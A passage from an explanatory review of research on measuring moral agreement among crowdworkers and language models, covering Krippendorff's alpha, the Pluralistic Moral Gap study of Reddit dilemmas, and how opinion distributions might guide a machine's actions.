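α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed among answers to the same rule and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The workers' score was −0.032, so two answers about the same rule differed about as much as two answers about different rules.

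The workers were guessing what other people think, and alpha can be low when most rules are about equally popular, because there are then few real differences between the rules to detect. A low alpha therefore doesn't mean that Americans disagree about everything. But it suggests that one worker's estimate contains very little information about how widely people accept a rule, and most of the agreement labels in the rest of the corpus come from one worker per rule.

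Eleven language models, including GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3.1, answered the same question. Their alpha ranged from 0.109 to 0.155, depending on the prompt. Galarnyk and colleagues suggest that models may leave out minority views because the models agree with one another more than people do. The difference in alpha is consistent with this, but 0.155 is still weak agreement.

They also compared each model's answers with the most common answers in different groups of workers. Among the age groups, all 11 models came closest to one under 40. Among the income groups, eight models came closest to workers earning $75,000 to $100,000 and three to those earning under $30,000. The higher-income group had only 15 members, with an average of seven or eight per rule, so one or two people could easily change its most common answer. So the evidence that the models resemble younger workers is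 stronger than the evidence that they resemble richer ones.

### Models and the spread of opinion on Reddit

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested whether models can match how divided people are. They took posts from r/AmITheAsshole, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them without the forum's jargon, and kept 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 readers' judgments, an average of 32 each. They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it and calculated

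gap = |share of people who call the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|

The best single model, OpenAI's o1, had an average gap of 0.23. A panel that drew its answers from several models did slightly better, at 0.22. Models came close to people's judgments when nearly everyone agreed, but the panel's gap rose to about 0.3 on the most divided dilemmas. In these cases, even the best models often repeated one verdict, usually that the act was acceptable.

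The models were barely better than a coin toss at predicting the spread of opinion, even if they often identified the majority side. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas range evenly from a 50–50 split to complete agreement, so about 75% of people are on the majority side in the average dilemma. A program that tossed a coin for every answer would therefore have an average gap of about 0.25, as would a program that always gave the majority's verdict.

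Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons people and models gave into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy ranked first for both, with 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models' emphasis on autonomy complicates the explanation of Delphi's ranking. These are general-purpose models, so a strong preference for autonomy can evidently arise without Delphi's training set and may come partly from pretraining.

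To widen the range, Russo and colleagues added a few values to each prompt, chosen at random according to how often people mention them when discussing that topic. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08 overall, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on divided dilemmas. The overall figure is the better evidence of success, because coin tosses would also score about 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. However, the frequencies came from people's explanations in the same dataset, so the method used information about the opinions it was trying to reproduce and might do less well with a different group of people.

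### From a distribution to an action

Predicting the share of people who hold each view solves some of the problems with a single label. It preserves minority opinions and separates close cases from clear ones. It also removes the contradiction in the promise example. Of the annotators Ana, Ben and Carla, two thirds think the promise binds, two thirds think keeping it is harmless and one third think breaking it is wrong, and these three statements don't conflict.

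The shares still describe a particular group, so predicting Reddit users' opinions more accurately does not show what other people think. The shares also omit reasons unless researchers ask for them. A result such as "two thirds say it is not wrong" does not distinguish Ben's outweighed promise from Carla's cancelled one, and neither did the majority label.

Fraser and colleagues raise the hardest problem, which is what a machine should do if 70% of annotators think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong. The percentages can't settle this because they don't measure how likely the action is to be wrong or how serious the wrong would be. A robot giving a speech at a funeral should probably leave out a joke that 30% of the guests would find deeply hurtful, but a booking system should sell a woman a ticket even if 30% of people object to women travelling alone.

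Even a clear majority may be a poor guide to how a machine should act. Fraser and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about self-driving cars in which most participants preferred a car to hit overweight people rather than athletes. Fraser and colleagues think nobody should program this preference into a car. Even if the survey describes its participants accurately, the reason to reject their preference has to come from a principle, such as that everyone's life counts equally.
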